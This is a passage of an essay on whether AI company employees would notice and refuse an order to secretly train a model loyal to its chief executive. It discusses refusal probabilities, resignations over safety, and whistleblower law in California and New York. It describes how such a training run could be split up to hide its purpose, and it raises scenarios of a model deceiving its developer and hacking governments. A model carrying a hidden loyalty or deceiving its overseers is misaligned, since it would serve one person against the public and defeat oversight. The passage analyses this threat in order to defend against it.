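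Such a story would be easier to believe because much of the work would look familiar. AI companies routinely train their models to prioritize some people's instructions over others', and they keep many details confidential for good reasons. An improper order would differ in whose interests the model serves and who knows about it, but those differences may not be obvious from a file of training examples.

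Splitting up the work can hide its purpose from the people doing it. One person prepares data about how the model should treat certain requests, another runs a training job with an uninformative name, and a third changes the permissions on a folder. If ten people contribute, perhaps only two could tell what the result is for. With *p* at 10%, the chance that at least one of those two refuses is 19%. The other eight, like Pat at the helmet company, might have refused if they had understood, but they never face the decision. A security engineer or auditor who can see all the records has the best chance of working out the purpose.

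### Whether the likely resisters should leave

Some of the people most likely to notice and refuse an improper order have already resigned, and others face pressure to follow. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an appeal to staff at the leading companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others are doing the same.

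Bengio quotes Coxon's explanation that colleagues stayed because they had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and hoped to make their own part of it as safe as they could. That acceptance is a bad sign for anyone relying on them to refuse an order, because someone who has decided she can't stop the race may also decide she can't stop a secret training run.

The case for staying is also strong. Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. Someone who has left can't refuse the order or notice the undocumented training examples. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would refuse, and half of those 100 resign over safety. The share who would refuse falls from 10% to about 5%. If a plan needs ten employees chosen at random, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 65% to 42%.

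That example probably exaggerates the loss, because the chief executive wouldn't choose people at random. He would avoid anyone known to worry about safety, so their departure might hardly change how the people he chose would respond. Losing such employees would matter more among those who test models and read logs, especially if the company replaced them with less suspicious people. The people who resign over strategy also might not be the ones who would refuse an order. A colleague who accepts the general risks of the AI race, and so stays after others resign, may still refuse to help with a coup.

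Leaving has benefits that the arithmetic omits. A former employee can speak with less to fear, as the known sources at Theranos did. Resignations also attract attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern about AI that followed Coxon's resignation and grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. If that concern leads to outside audits, the audits could protect against hidden loyalties better than a few extra insiders would.

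Bengio is also recruiting the people he is warning. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in whether they leave their jobs, but LawZero also makes leaving easier because they would have somewhere to go.

Employees who stay at a lab so that they can refuse an improper order may overestimate how readily they would do so, like the students who only read about the Amsterdam experiment. They will also gain friends and shares, and perhaps promotions, before any such order arrives, which may make refusing harder. Staying protects the public better if they prepare beforehand, for example by agreeing with a colleague what they would both refuse to do and finding out whom they could tell.

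### What the law protects in California and New York

Where employees work partly determines whom they can safely tell. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that develop the most advanced AI. It protects a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety organisations. According to the text published by FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

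LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that all employees are protected when they report a breach of SB 53, but only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk without a breach. It also finds that who counts as covered is unclear. A safety tester probably does, but an engineer who manages the computers and is asked to run a strange training job may not.

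A secretly loyal model fits the act's definition of catastrophic risk poorly. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model that breaks into government computers on the chief executive's instructions has human oversight, because he is directing it.

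The act separately defines critical safety incidents. One, set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A hidden loyalty might qualify if "developer" means the company as a whole, but not if the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's. An employee might do better to argue that the scheme made the company's published safety commitments false, which could itself breach the act.

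The act also excludes lawful federal government activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful government work can still endanger people, as nuclear tests in Nevada did. This exclusion could matter if leaders presented the order as part of a government contract.

California law requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. The law withholds a summary from any officer or director accused in the report. But an investigator who works for the chief executive may struggle to investigate him, and if only three people knew about the order, anonymity won't hide which of them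 reported it.

Older and more general laws may protect a refusal better. California bars employers from retaliating against any employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law, whatever their job. New York's Labor Law 740 protects private-sector employees who report or refuse to take part in unlawful or dangerous activity. *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (Caffera, 2021) says employees only have to reasonably believe that the employer's conduct is illegal or a danger to public health and safety. Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) quotes wording that covers disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job.

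Hacking a government would plainly be illegal, but training a model to favour one man might not be, at least until he used it. An employee who refused at the training stage, when refusal would do the most good, could therefore have the weakest legal claim.

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, but it's uncertain how much protection it will add. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described protections in an early version of the bill. The sponsor and the governor then agreed to replace much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* still lists employee protections after the March 2026 amendments, but an employee would be wise to have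 a lawyer check the final statute before relying on them.

Anthropic's stock market listing gives its employees another federal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Hiding the fact that the company's main product serves its chief executive could well be such a fraud. OpenAI's employees won't have the same protection unless their company lists too.

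These laws mostly help after an employer has retaliated. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* reports that a New York employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial, future lost pay, punitive damages and a civil penalty of $10,000. That penalty is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Punitive damages might be large enough to matter, but the employee has to keep the lawsuit going long enough to win them.
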